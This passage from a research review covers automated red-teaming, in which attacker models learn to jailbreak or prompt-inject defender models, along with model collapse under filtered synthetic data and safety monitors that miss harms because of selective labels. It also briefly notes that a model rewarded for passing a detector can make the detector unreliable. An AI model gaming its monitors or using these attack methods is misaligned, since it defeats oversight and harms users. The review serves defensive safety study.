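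It is also unclear whether the successful attacks exploit a real weakness in the defender or are ones that the classifier tends to mislabel as successful. Neither a person nor a second judge checked the classifier's labels. If mislabeling explains the attacks' success, the attacker has converged on the classifier's errors, and training on its attacks would do little to improve security.

The evidence that defender updates delay narrowing is weaker than it looks in the table, because each arm is a single run. The two arms with the normal learning rate had identical settings until the first defender update, which comes after the second attacker update, but their ADR already differed by 0.16 by then. The frozen arm had also made two very large early updates, which may have pushed it towards narrow attacks. The 0.891 is also unusually high, since the three earlier runs with a learning defender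 had fallen to between 0.70 and 0.76 by the same stage. A frozen defender may still speed up narrowing, but one run isn't enough to establish by how much. The finding that training the defender doesn't *prevent* narrowing is much better supported, since it held in all four runs at the normal learning rate.

The size of the effect is harder to measure because the trained attackers wrote attacks 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as before, and the encoder places longer attacks closer together. After adjustment for length, the final ADR was 0.68 with both models training, 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.84 with half the learning rate. All three values are still below 1, but the adjustment is imprecise because most of the attacks fell into the longest length band. A different encoder might also give different values.

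### Why self-play looked more varied

Liu and colleagues found that no tactic exceeded 30% of their attacks under self-play. This does not necessarily contradict Tava's result, because the measures differ. A count of tactics doesn't show whether the attacks within each tactic are becoming copies of one another. In Tava's third co-training run, the largest of seven families made up only 32% of the successes at the end, yet the spread between attacks had fallen by 37%.

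Embedding distance has the opposite weakness, because it depends only partly on strategy. In *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two attacks that used the same strategy for the same request were already about 0.3 apart, and changing the strategy raised the distance only to about 0.4. Changing the request made a much larger difference. ADR removes the effect of the request by comparing attacks on the same one, but much of what it measures is still wording and detail rather than strategy.

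The length of a run also matters, because variety can rise before it falls. In two of Tava's first three runs, ADR rose to 1.41 and 1.66 within the first two updates. In the later arm where both models trained, ADR stayed above 1 from the third update to the ninth. If these runs had ended during those periods, training would have appeared to make the attacks more varied.

The strength of the opponent may be the most important difference. Each of Tava's defender updates takes only about 12 small steps, and the attacker was still succeeding in 57% to 65% of its training attacks at the end, so training put little pressure on it to change them. Liu and colleagues updated both roles at every step, and their defender became much harder to break. A defender that learns quickly may preserve variety where a slow one doesn't, but neither study varied the defender's speed to test this. Faster learning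 wouldn't be a complete answer, since GPT-Red's attacker also narrowed against a single learning defender in preliminary runs.

### Remedies that have been tried

Smaller updates mostly delay the narrowing. With half the learning rate, Tava's attacker kept more of its variety but succeeded less often. In the periods when 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.71 with half the learning rate and 0.87 with the normal rate. Only a few measurements fall in that range, but they show no sign that slower training produces more varied attacks of the same strength.

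A novelty reward targets the cause Tava suspects. In the three-type example, suppose the loop subtracts half of a type's current share from its success rate before selecting. The shares then settle at about 53%, 33% and 13%, because a type's score falls as it becomes more common. The reward works only if the loop can recognise two attacks as the same type. If every rewording counts as new, the penalty never applies to the dominant strategy, and the collapse continues.

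Curiosity-driven red teaming, an earlier method, adds a novelty objective of this kind. According to Song and colleagues, it rewards differences in content rather than in strategy, and it lets the attacker choose what to ask for. The attacker can then earn the novelty reward by changing the subject. R-Zero's reward also penalises repetition, but Huang and colleagues suspect that its questions still became less varied.

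He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in two recent methods for generating prompt injections in *PIPETTE*. RL-Hammer has been studied with rewards for differences in wording or embedding, and PISmith encourages entropy, the approach that Bullwinkel and colleagues borrowed. Both kept generating attacks that used similar strategies, though rephrased sentences or unrelated text could make the attacks look different.

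Two newer rewards are therefore designed to measure strategy directly. CoFiBreak gives one bonus for strategies that are rare among the attacks on the same request and another for novelty, which it measures after removing information about the request from each embedding. Only attacks that work well enough can earn either bonus. Song and colleagues report 1.6 to 2 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest rival methods found, without a loss of attack success. PIPETTE instead breaks successful attacks down into reusable components and rewards an attack that the components found so far can't explain.

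An archive leaves the reward unchanged but limits which attacks compete with each other. Rainbow Teaming, the best-known example, uses quality-diversity search, which typically sorts attacks into a grid of categories and keeps the best ones in each cell. A weak category survives because its attacks compete only with each other. However, somebody has to choose the categories, and the attacks within a cell can still become alike. DuoGuard gets similar protection more simply, by rewriting every seed in every round, however easy the rewrites are to detect. AutoDAN-Turbo, a related method, builds attacks from a growing library of strategies. In Song and colleagues' comparison, it kept a moderate level of variety and was more effective than the most varied rival, but it took about 2.6 to 3.6 seconds per attack, compared with a fraction of a second for small trained attackers.

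Training against several defenders helps only if the attacker can distinguish them. Suppose one attack succeeds 80% of the time against defender A and 20% against defender B, while another succeeds 30% of the time against A and 60% against B. If the attacker can't identify which defender it faces, the attacks average 50% and 45%, and the first takes over as before. GPT-Red can identify the defender by testing drafts. Bullwinkel and colleagues also propose a pool of defenders for AdvGRPO but haven't tested one.

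### Whether variety makes a better defender

More varied attacks are useful to a developer only if they lead to a more robust defender. A study by He and colleagues offers some of the most direct evidence on this. During training against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, PISmith's attacks succeeded 68.75% of the time and RL-Hammer's 33.39%. The researchers then trained a defender on each method's successful attacks and tested both defenders with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. PISmith's attacks produced the less robust defender, even though they had succeeded more often during training. The strongest of the unseen attacks succeeded against it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% against the defender trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

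He et al. attribute this partly to narrow strategies, so other differences between the two methods may also contribute. Bullwinkel et al. found the opposite, with the larger and stronger attacker producing the safer defender. The two results are compatible if a stronger attacker improves the defender only when its strength doesn't come from repeating one trick.

PIPETTE's defenders kept the success rate of adaptive attacks between 0% and 10% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. They did nearly as well on ordinary tasks as before. PIPETTE also trains the defender in a new way, so this result can't show how much the wider range of attacks contributed.

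A developer can also widen the defender's training data without fixing the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding jailbreaks from outside sources, which would play the same role as the real pictures in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment. This should be easy to try. DAN would be a natural test because AdvGRPO's defender did worst on it, as long as none of the added jailbreaks came from DAN.

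## Repeated training on filtered synthetic data

A generator can lose variety even if nothing in the loop rewards particular outputs. When each model trains on a finite sample of the previous model's output, sampling errors add up over the rounds. This gradual loss of quality and variety is called model collapse. The result goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Closed loops usually add a judge that filters the output before the next round. A good enough filter can prevent collapse, but over many rounds it also moves the model towards the outputs the judge accepts, whether or not its judgments are correct.

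### How chance removes rare cases

Suppose a set of 1,000 attacks contains three of a rare type. A model learns each type's share exactly and writes 1,000 new attacks at random, and the next model trains only on those. The new set will contain three rare attacks on average, but it has a 5% chance of containing none. The type then can't return, because no later model sees an example of it. The chance that the type has disappeared is about 39% after five rounds and 60% after ten. If the first set had contained 30 such attacks, the chance after ten rounds would be 0.6%.

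Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved more generally that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original data. They also studied a model that fits a normal distribution to $n$ values, draws $n$ new ones and repeats. The distribution's standard deviation shrinks towards zero over roughly $n$ rounds. With 100 values per round, it would typically be about 37% of its original size after 100 rounds and 5% after 300.

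Language models can lose variety much faster than that. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that common ways of generating text favour likely words, so even a model that had learned the data perfectly would write too many typical sentences. If this bias removes 10% of the remaining variance in each round, only 12% of the original variance is left after 20 rounds, however large the samples are.

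To delay collapse, Shabgahi and colleagues change the training loss to ignore every token to which the model already gives a probability above some threshold, because models tend to be most confident about text they wrote themselves. In the normal-distribution example, this amounts to ignoring the values nearest the middle. Dropping the middle tenth raises the variance of the rest by about 11%, just enough to offset a 10% loss. They report that language models trained this way could use over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began. In their simulation, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the collapse, but 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

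### Replacing data and accumulating it

In the examples so far, each round's data replace the data from the round before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping everything. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a large set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of the same size, which either replaced the existing data or joined them, and a fresh model trained on the result. With replacement, the error on held-out stories rose over the rounds. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so "real" data here just means the data from before the loop.)

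Having more data explains only part of the benefit. Models trained on a wholly synthetic set that grew at the same rate still performed worse over time, though they declined more slowly.

Linear regression shows why. Each new batch of labels contains some noise, which adds to the error of every later model. With replacement, the newest batch is the whole training set, so every round adds the same amount of squared error. With accumulation, the batch from round $i$ is only $1/i$ of the data, and it adds about $1/i^2$ as much. A growing set that is regenerated in full each round falls in between, adding $1/i$. As multiples of the first model's squared error, the totals are:

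| Rounds | Replacement | Growing, wholly synthetic | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | At most $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ |

Accumulation therefore limits the error, but it doesn't make the model better than the first one. The limit depends on the theorem's conditions, which Zhang and Chen (2026) restate in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*: a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, no regularisation, and more examples per round than parameters. According to later work by Barzilai and Shamir, which they also cite, accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

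The experiments have exceptions too. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a simple image generator on faces, its error kept rising slowly even though the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures. They also mention an earlier experiment in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation, but that team used a different type of model and much less data.

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, report a condition that Xu, He and Cheng derived for training without any original data. The synthetic sample must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds if the estimates are unbiased, and faster still if they are biased. This fits the middle column of the table, where the set grows linearly and the error never stops rising.

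### How good a judge has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when a filter makes synthetic data safe to train on. Their model has two classes of points, and a share $p$ of the synthetic labels is wrong. The judge keeps a correctly labelled example with probability $\phi$ and a wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$. A new classifier then trains only on the examples that remain. With unlimited data, everything depends on whether $p$ is below a breakdown point:

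$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

The classifier becomes as good as the best possible one when $p < p_\star$, but learns the opposite of the right labels when $p > p_\star$. The condition $p < p_\star$ is equivalent to $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering.

With no filter, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are both 1 and the breakdown point is 50%. A filter that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones raises the breakdown point to 75%. If 70 of every 100 labels were wrong, this filter would keep 27 correct labels and 21 wrong ones, and in theory that small majority of correct labels is enough.

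This threshold is surprisingly low, but mined data can still miss it. In the earlier example of a detector with 99% accuracy, 52% of its apparent mistakes were still mislabelled after filtering, so a new detector trained only on those examples would fall below the threshold. Adding the seeds to the training set could easily bring it back above.

The theory predicts an all-or-nothing outcome because it assumes unlimited data, and real loops should change more gradually. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, that the theory treats wrong labels as random noise. A real generator makes systematic mistakes, and a judge may make the same ones.

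The experiments by Feng and colleagues support the idea that selecting good output is easier than producing it reliably. They trained a model to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task with exact answers. The model's top-ranked answer was within 1% of the truth about 20% of the time. Among 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that accurate 60% of the time, but the model couldn't identify which one.

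They also trained models on news summaries written by Llama-2. Unfiltered summaries produced a worse model than Llama-2, while summaries filtered even imperfectly produced a better one. Llama-3 is the stronger model, but it was less useful than Llama-2 for selecting these summaries. General ability is therefore a poor guide to $\psi/\phi$, which has to be measured on the generator's output.

### Where a filtered loop ends up

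The breakdown formula describes one round of filtering and training. Yi and colleagues follow the process over many rounds in linear regression, where the answer $y$ to an input $x$ is $x^\top \theta^\star$ plus noise, and the aim is to estimate the unknown parameters $\theta^\star$. The procedure works as follows:

1. Fit a first model to $n_0$ real examples.
2. Let the model generate answers to chosen inputs, with random noise added.
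3. Show each answer to a judge, which only accepts or rejects it.
4. Fit a new model to the accepted answers alone, then return to step 2.

The judge has its own idea of the parameters, $\theta_c$, and accepts an answer that is close enough to what $\theta_c$ would predict:

$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

The filter's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$. A smaller $r$ makes the filter more selective, and $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise. The model learns $\theta_c$ only indirectly, from the pattern of rejections over time.

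#### The short-term gain

The one-dimensional case shows how a filter can add information. The task is to estimate the average of a quantity whose standard deviation is 1. With $n_0$ real measurements, the expected squared error is $1/n_0$. After one round of generating and filtering, which leaves $n_1$ accepted values, it becomes approximately

$$\frac{m_2}{n_1} + m_1^2 + \frac{m_2^2 + m_1 m_3}{n_0}$$

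Here $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the mean, variance and third central moment of the noise that would get through the filter if the model were exactly right. The first term is new sampling error, which more synthetic data can remove. The second is the error caused by the judge's bias, and the third is what remains of the original error.

Suppose the judge accepts values within 1 of its centre and has no bias. Then $m_1$ is 0 and $m_2$ is about 0.29, so with plenty of synthetic data one round cuts the squared error by about 92%. If the judge's centre is off by 0.1, the bias term adds about 0.005 to the squared error. Filtering then helps only if the model started from fewer than about 180 real measurements. A model that started from more is already accurate enough that filtering increases its error.

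#### The long-term limit

Over $k$ rounds, the distance from the judge's centre obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k - \theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\, \mathbb{E}\|\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2 + d\sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{\rho^{2(k-j)-1}}{n_j}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $\sigma$ is the noise level, $n_j$ is the number of accepted examples per parameter in round $j$, and $\rho$ is a number below 1. The first term is the influence of the starting model, which fades. The second is sampling error, which vanishes if the samples keep growing. The truth, $\theta^\star$, doesn't appear in the formula at all. The model converges to what the judge believes.

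The judge's selectivity affects only how fast the model converges. In one dimension, $\rho$ is about 0.29 if the judge accepts values within 1 standard deviation of its centre, 0.5 within 1.4 and 0.77 within 2. A stricter judge doesn't reduce the final error, and if the judge is biased, making it stricter brings the model to the wrong answer sooner.

A toy recursion, invented for illustration, makes this easy to follow. The truth is 0, the judge's centre is 0.3, and each round moves the model halfway to the judge:

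$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - x_t)$$

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.475 | 0.388 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.3 |
| −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.3 |

Since the truth is 0, each number's distance from 0 is its error. The model that starts at 1.0 improves throughout, and the one that starts at 0.1 gets steadily worse. The error of the model that starts at −0.2 falls to 0.05 in the first round, then rises above 0.2, so a developer who tested it only after round 1 would wrongly conclude that the loop works.

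The theorem also requires the judge to reject values that are too high as well as values that are too low. Yi and colleagues prove that if a judge accepts everything on one side of a cut-off, the estimate keeps becoming more extreme. Real judges often work this way. DuoGuard, for example, keeps rewrites of harmful seeds that score 3 or higher and has no upper cut-off to exclude the most blatant ones. Its generator is unlikely to become steadily more extreme in the same way, because the scale stops at 5 and every round starts from the original seeds. But a loop that rewrote its own rewrites would lack the second safeguard.

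### How the theory fared in experiments

Simulated regressions followed the predictions closely, as expected, since they satisfy most of the assumptions. With a biased judge, the estimate settled at the judge's centre over 60 rounds, and it settled faster when the judge was stricter. Random inputs and differently shaped acceptance regions gave similar results.

The image experiment is a better test. Yi and colleagues first trained a small generator on only 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and trained a discriminator on up to 60,000 real images. In each of 40 rounds, the generator trained on the 10% of its own images that the discriminator rated most realistic. These were selected separately for each digit so that easy digits didn't dominate the training data. The researchers measured the results with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).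 The best filtered version reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Training without filtering severely degraded the output.

The improvement came from the judge's extra knowledge. With judges trained on fewer real images, the generator plateaued early or declined. When the generator itself started from all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved it, though it still prevented collapse.

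Whether the generator appears to improve also depends on the measure. In related runs of 50 rounds, Yi and colleagues also tracked a loss that reflects how well the generator accounts for real test images. This loss improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending near 111, compared with 92 for a generator trained on all the real data. FID, a measure of appearance, kept improving in the later rounds because the judge selected for realistic appearance. They also suspect that the judge rejected unusual digits too often, which would reduce variety.

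Their language experiment is less informative about unsupervised loops. A 135-million-parameter model wrote news summaries for 15 rounds and trained each time on the best 12.5%. Its scores rose early and then levelled off. But the judge ranked the summaries by their overlap with human-written reference summaries, which a loop without human data wouldn't have. A model trained without the filter also stayed near its starting score, so the experiment shows that a filter can improve a model, but not that one was needed to prevent collapse.

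A more general limitation is that the theory measures quality by the distance to one true set of parameters. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that this combines accuracy and variety into a single number, and that natural language may have no single true model to converge to.

### Newer filters and newer failures

A filter that corrects the model, rather than only rejecting poor examples, might avoid some of these limits. Han and colleagues train a neural network as the filter and add a term to its loss that penalises selections that don't bring the next estimate sufficiently closer to a reference value. They describe recursive training as a random walk away from the truth, which the filter steers back. In simulations with normal distributions of up to 25 dimensions, filtered estimates stayed near the true average while unfiltered ones drifted away.

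The abstract claims that the method works "even with constant sample sizes", but the proof assumes that the noise in each step shrinks to zero, which normally requires samples that keep growing. The simulations also use growing samples. The method seems to remove only the need for fast growth.

The source of the reference value is a bigger problem. To train the filter, Han and colleagues labelled the 70% of simulated points closest to the true average as good, which gives the filter nearly the answer it is supposed to help find. In Yi and colleagues' terms, the filter is a judge with almost no bias. Han and colleagues don't show how to get such a judge when the truth is unknown, and they list this dependence on a high-quality reference as a limitation.

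Zhang and Chen found that recursive labels can do damage before the final model is trained. Many statistical methods begin with a screening step, which ranks the available variables by how strongly they relate to the labels and discards the rest. If the labels come from the previous round's model, the ranking reflects what that model learned, not the original data. Screening can then discard a relevant variable, and later training on the remaining variables cannot fully replace it unless they carry the same information.

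In their theory, each labelling model trains on fewer examples than there are variables, so it captures only part of the signal. With $r$ examples and $v$ uncorrelated variables, the signal after $g$ rounds is on average $(r/v)^g$ of its original strength. If $r$ is half of $v$, about 3% is left after five rounds. In the noiseless version of this case, the screening eventually does no better than picking variables at random. If three of 1,000 variables matter and the screening keeps 100, it would then keep all three only about 0.1% of the time.

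Keeping some real labels preserves part of the signal, but noise in a small sample may still hide it. Accumulating data also enlarges the sample, which helps only if the relevant variables still rank high enough in the combined data. Correlations between variables can reverse the ranking, and more data would then reinforce the wrong ranking.

Zhang and Chen tested these remedies on 71 observations of 4,088 gene-expression variables, using three screening methods. Replacing real labels with recursive ones changed which variables the screening selected, and models fitted to those variables did worse even when they trained on real labels. Keeping half of the real labels generally helped. Accumulation gave the lowest loss for models trained on the recursive labels, but it preserved the original choice of variables less reliably with one of the three methods.

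### What carries over to detectors

In a detector loop, the detector usually doesn't write its own training examples. HASTE and SESG use generators with fixed weights, so errors can't build up in the generator from round to round, although HASTE's prompts can still become less varied. DuoGuard's generator learns from its own output, but rewriting every seed in each round keeps rare types of prompt in the data.

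A fixed judge combined with a fixed generator also creates a different bias from the one in the toy recursion. If the judge wrongly treats medical questions about poisons as harmful, it will reject those correctly labelled harmless and accept those mislabelled harmful. The detector learns this mistake from the first filtered batch, and later batches repeat it without making it worse. The slow drift towards the judge occurs only if the trained model writes or labels the next round's data, as R-Zero's model does.

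DuoGuard and SESG keep their original data and train each new detector afresh, which resembles the safer of the two arrangements that Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared. The bound on the error still doesn't apply to them directly, because it assumes that each batch is an ordinary sample of a model's output. These loops favour examples that the detector got wrong, which are more likely to be mislabelled. Mislabelled examples stay in the accumulated data, so a wrong label from the first round can influence every later detector.

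The larger the seeds' share of the training data, the more they protect a loop from a biased judge. In the toy recursion, if correct real data pointing to 0 make up half of every round, the model settles at 0.1 instead of 0.3. If they make up a tenth, it settles at about 0.25. A loop that adds synthetic examples every round while its seed set stays the same size gradually loses this protection, unless it gives the seeds more weight.

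The published detector experiments are mostly too short to show a slow decline. DuoGuard and SPARED stopped after two rounds, whereas the loss in the digit experiment began to worsen only after 10 to 15 rounds. Detecting such a reversal would take a longer run and a held-out test set labeled by neither the detector nor the loop's judge.

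## Monitors that select their own training data in use

In the loops described so far, each generated example gets a label, whether correct or not, from its seed, a program or a judge. A monitor that learns from live traffic doesn't get a label for every example. Reviewers usually examine only the cases it flags, so its hits and false alarms become labelled training data, while its misses go unrecorded.

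Suppose a filter screens 100,000 messages a week, 1,000 of them harmful. It flags 1,000 messages, and reviewers find that 800 are harmful and 200 are harmless. They never see the 200 harmful messages that it missed. If a new kind of scam then adds 500 messages that the filter also misses, its recall drops from 80% to 53%, but the reviewers' figures stay the same. Retraining can make matters worse if the developer counts every unflagged message as harmless, because the harmful messages that the filter missed are then labeled harmless in its training data.

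### Labels that depend on the decision

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes cases in which decision-makers' choices determine which outcomes are observed. Its main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes aren't a random sample. Comparing a model with the judges can therefore mislead, especially if the judges noticed something that the records leave out.

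The paper's remedy, contraction, relies on differences between judges. A lenient judge releases more people, so the court knows more outcomes. From the people this judge released, the evaluator removes those the model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compares failures to appear among the rest with those among the people the stricter judge released. A single filter with one threshold does not provide similar differences in leniency.

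A monitor's situation is closer to "apple tasting", in which a learner can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) gives the example of fraud, where a company must investigate a transaction to learn right away whether it was fraudulent.

### How recorded counts depart from true rates

Selective labels do more damage when past findings decide where to look next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* using an urn with balls of two colours, one for recorded crimes in area A and the other for those in area B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides which area the only police officer visits. The ball goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

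Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of balls, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the chances of finding a crime on a visit. The probability that the next recorded crime comes from A is

$$\frac{n_A \lambda_A}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B}$$

The counts therefore measure the crime rate multiplied by the attention each area has received. If the two rates are equal, the long-run division of patrols is random, with probabilities that depend only on the starting counts. With one ball of each colour at the start, every division is equally likely.

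If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the patrols should be divided 48% to 52%. In the limit, the urn instead settles on B alone with probability 1, but this happens extremely slowly if old records are never removed. If the areas start with equal counts, and we ignore chance, the number of records has to grow more than ten-billion-fold before B has 90% of them. Over any realistic period, the starting counts and early luck matter more than the small difference in rates. But if old records expire, each complete replacement of the records multiplies B's odds by 1.1, and B reaches 90% after about 23 replacements.

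Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to simulate patrols in two Oakland neighborhoods with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of being removed after every round. The first neighborhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 days it was receiving nearly all of them.

Reports from residents help because they don't depend on where the officer goes. For rates of 10% and 11%, the paper's formula gives these long-run shares for area A, which should get 47.6%:

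| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 46% |

When the rates are this close, even a modest independent source of labels therefore prevents most of the runaway effect. The calculation assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate in both areas. Reports to a safety filter are unlikely to be as even, because a scam victim may complain but a user who asked for harmful instructions and got them has no reason to.

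### Correcting for where the monitor looked

The system can correct for this by discounting each finding according to how likely it was to look there. Suppose the officer makes 900 visits to A and 100 to B, and finds 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. A's raw count is about eight times B's. If the system keeps each record from A with probability 10% and each record from B with probability 90%, about 9 and 9.9 remain, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11. Dividing each count by the area's share of visits gives the same ratio (100 to 110) without discarding any records.

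In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn settled near the right division. Filtering the input to PredPol, a commercial policing system, brought its predictions close to the right values on average, though they remained noisy. These simulations assume that officers discover crimes at the true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if this assumption is wrong.

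The correction also can't recover information from a place that nobody visits. A filter has the same problem if its reviewers never look at unflagged messages, because there are no findings from those messages to reweight.

### Looking at some cases at random

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied the same problem in insurance, where companies usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. They prove that the standard formula for updating the model remains correct under this kind of selection. But the investigated claims may never contain the information needed to estimate the model correctly. In their simulations, always choosing the top claim could leave the model permanently wrong. Drawing claims at random, in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud, appeared to lead the model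 to the right answer. The general conditions under which random selection works remain a conjecture.

Random audits have to cover many messages when harm is rare. If one unflagged message in 1,000 is harmful, a random audit of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of finding none, and an audit needs about 3,000 messages for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A developer can audit suspicious messages more often, provided that every message has some known chance of selection and the developer reweights the results to account for those chances. If a judge model does the auditing, the developer also has to consider how the judge's bias builds up over many rounds.

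Old audits raise a further question, because the traffic may have changed since. Jie Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past data alone can't establish the current error rate. Two situations can produce identical records up to now, while the automatic decisions being made today are all correct in one and all wrong in the other. Some assumption about the speed of change is unavoidable. The paper's rule allows automation only if

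$$U + L \times \text{age} \le \alpha$$

where $U$ is an upper confidence bound on the error rate in random audits, $L$ is the assumed maximum rate of change, "age" is the average age of the audited cases, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate.

For example, with a 1% limit on the error rate and a single test at 95% confidence, 299 error-free audits are enough if the error rate doesn't change over time. If the rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day and the audited cases are ten days old on average, the possible rise uses up half of the limit, and 598 error-free audits are needed. If the cases are 20 days old on average, it uses up the whole limit, and no number of audits is enough.

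Jie Deng tested the rule on three financial-crime datasets by hiding the known labels and revealing a random sample after a delay. With $L$ set to zero, the most favourable assumption, the rule automated 84%, 67% and 81% of decisions. People still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% of all cases, partly because they also had to audit some automated decisions. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many eventually added more work than they saved.

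### Late labels and adapting opponents

Delayed labels alone are a milder problem than selective labelling. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an ordinary accuracy estimate only lags if neither the delay nor the choice of labelled cases depends on the model or the true label. If either does, selection bias appears.

In fraud detection, feedback can be slow. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one real system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. Manual reviews return results within minutes or hours, as *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) notes, but they cover only the cases someone chose to review.

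Fraudsters can change their methods before the labels arrive. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that, until then, a system can detect such a change only if the transactions themselves start to look different. It would miss a switch to fraud that resembles ordinary purchases. AdaptiveGuard's novelty trigger failed on political misinformation for a similar reason.

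SESG's monitoring is meant to reduce this blind spot by comparing meaning. It measures how far each conversation lies from its ten nearest training examples and sets aside those beyond the 99th percentile of the same distances within the training data. If at least 30 of these form a cluster, security staff decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise. Harm that closely resembles existing training examples would still go undetected. Ming and colleagues say new categories are discovered mainly through customers, so SESG also depends on outside reports.

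### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A monitor changes its traffic as well as its labels, because people respond to what it blocks. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that influence the data they later meet. If $D(\theta)$ is the data that result from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, retraining follows

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(z; \theta)]$$

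A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. The best model is the one with the lowest loss on the data it produces, and it may not be stable.

Their coin example shows why. A feature $x$ is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \theta x$. The prediction affects the coin, whose real probability of heads is $\frac{1}{2} + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$. Suppose $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2. Starting from $\theta = 0$, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and eventually settles at 0.25. There the predictions match the real probabilities, and the average squared error is 0.1875. At $\theta = 0.333$, the model predicts an 83% chance of heads when $x = 1$, but the real chance is 77%. Its error is still lower, at 0.1833, because the stronger predictions make the coin more one-sided and so easier to predict.

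Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon \, \frac{\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can shift when the model changes, $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is always the one the model rates less likely, so the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A filter that blocks only last month's most common scam would alternate in the same way if scammers kept switching between two methods.

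A neural-network detector doesn't meet the curvature condition in general. The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, but attackers remember what worked before. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. A review also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes convergence results for data that change over time and for several models that retrain at once. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that low-regret algorithms, whose total loss stays close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight, reach stability without such tight control over retraining.

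Stability is a weak goal for a monitor with selective labels, because the monitor can be stable while repeating the same mistakes. If a filter misses every example of a scam and never gets a label for one, its retraining data contains nothing to correct the error. When the monitored system is itself a model in training, rewarding it for passing a detector can make the detector a less reliable measure of the model's behaviour.

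### Learning from user reports

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter that learns from occasional user reports without changing its weights. A language model turns the reports into written rules, and the filter receives the relevant rules with each new case. Where similar reports disagree, LiSA adds narrower rules for cases of that kind.

A general rule takes effect only after enough evidence supports it. Its confidence is a low quantile of the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+s, 1+c)$, where $s$ is the number of later cases that confirmed the rule and $c$ is the number that contradicted it. At the 5% quantile, a rule with no contradictions scores 0.22 after one confirmation and 0.76 after ten, while simple accuracy would give it a perfect score in both cases.

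The researchers simulated deployment on three benchmarks and flipped some of the reported labels at random. These are average F1 scores on a fixed test set:

| Method | No wrong reports | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
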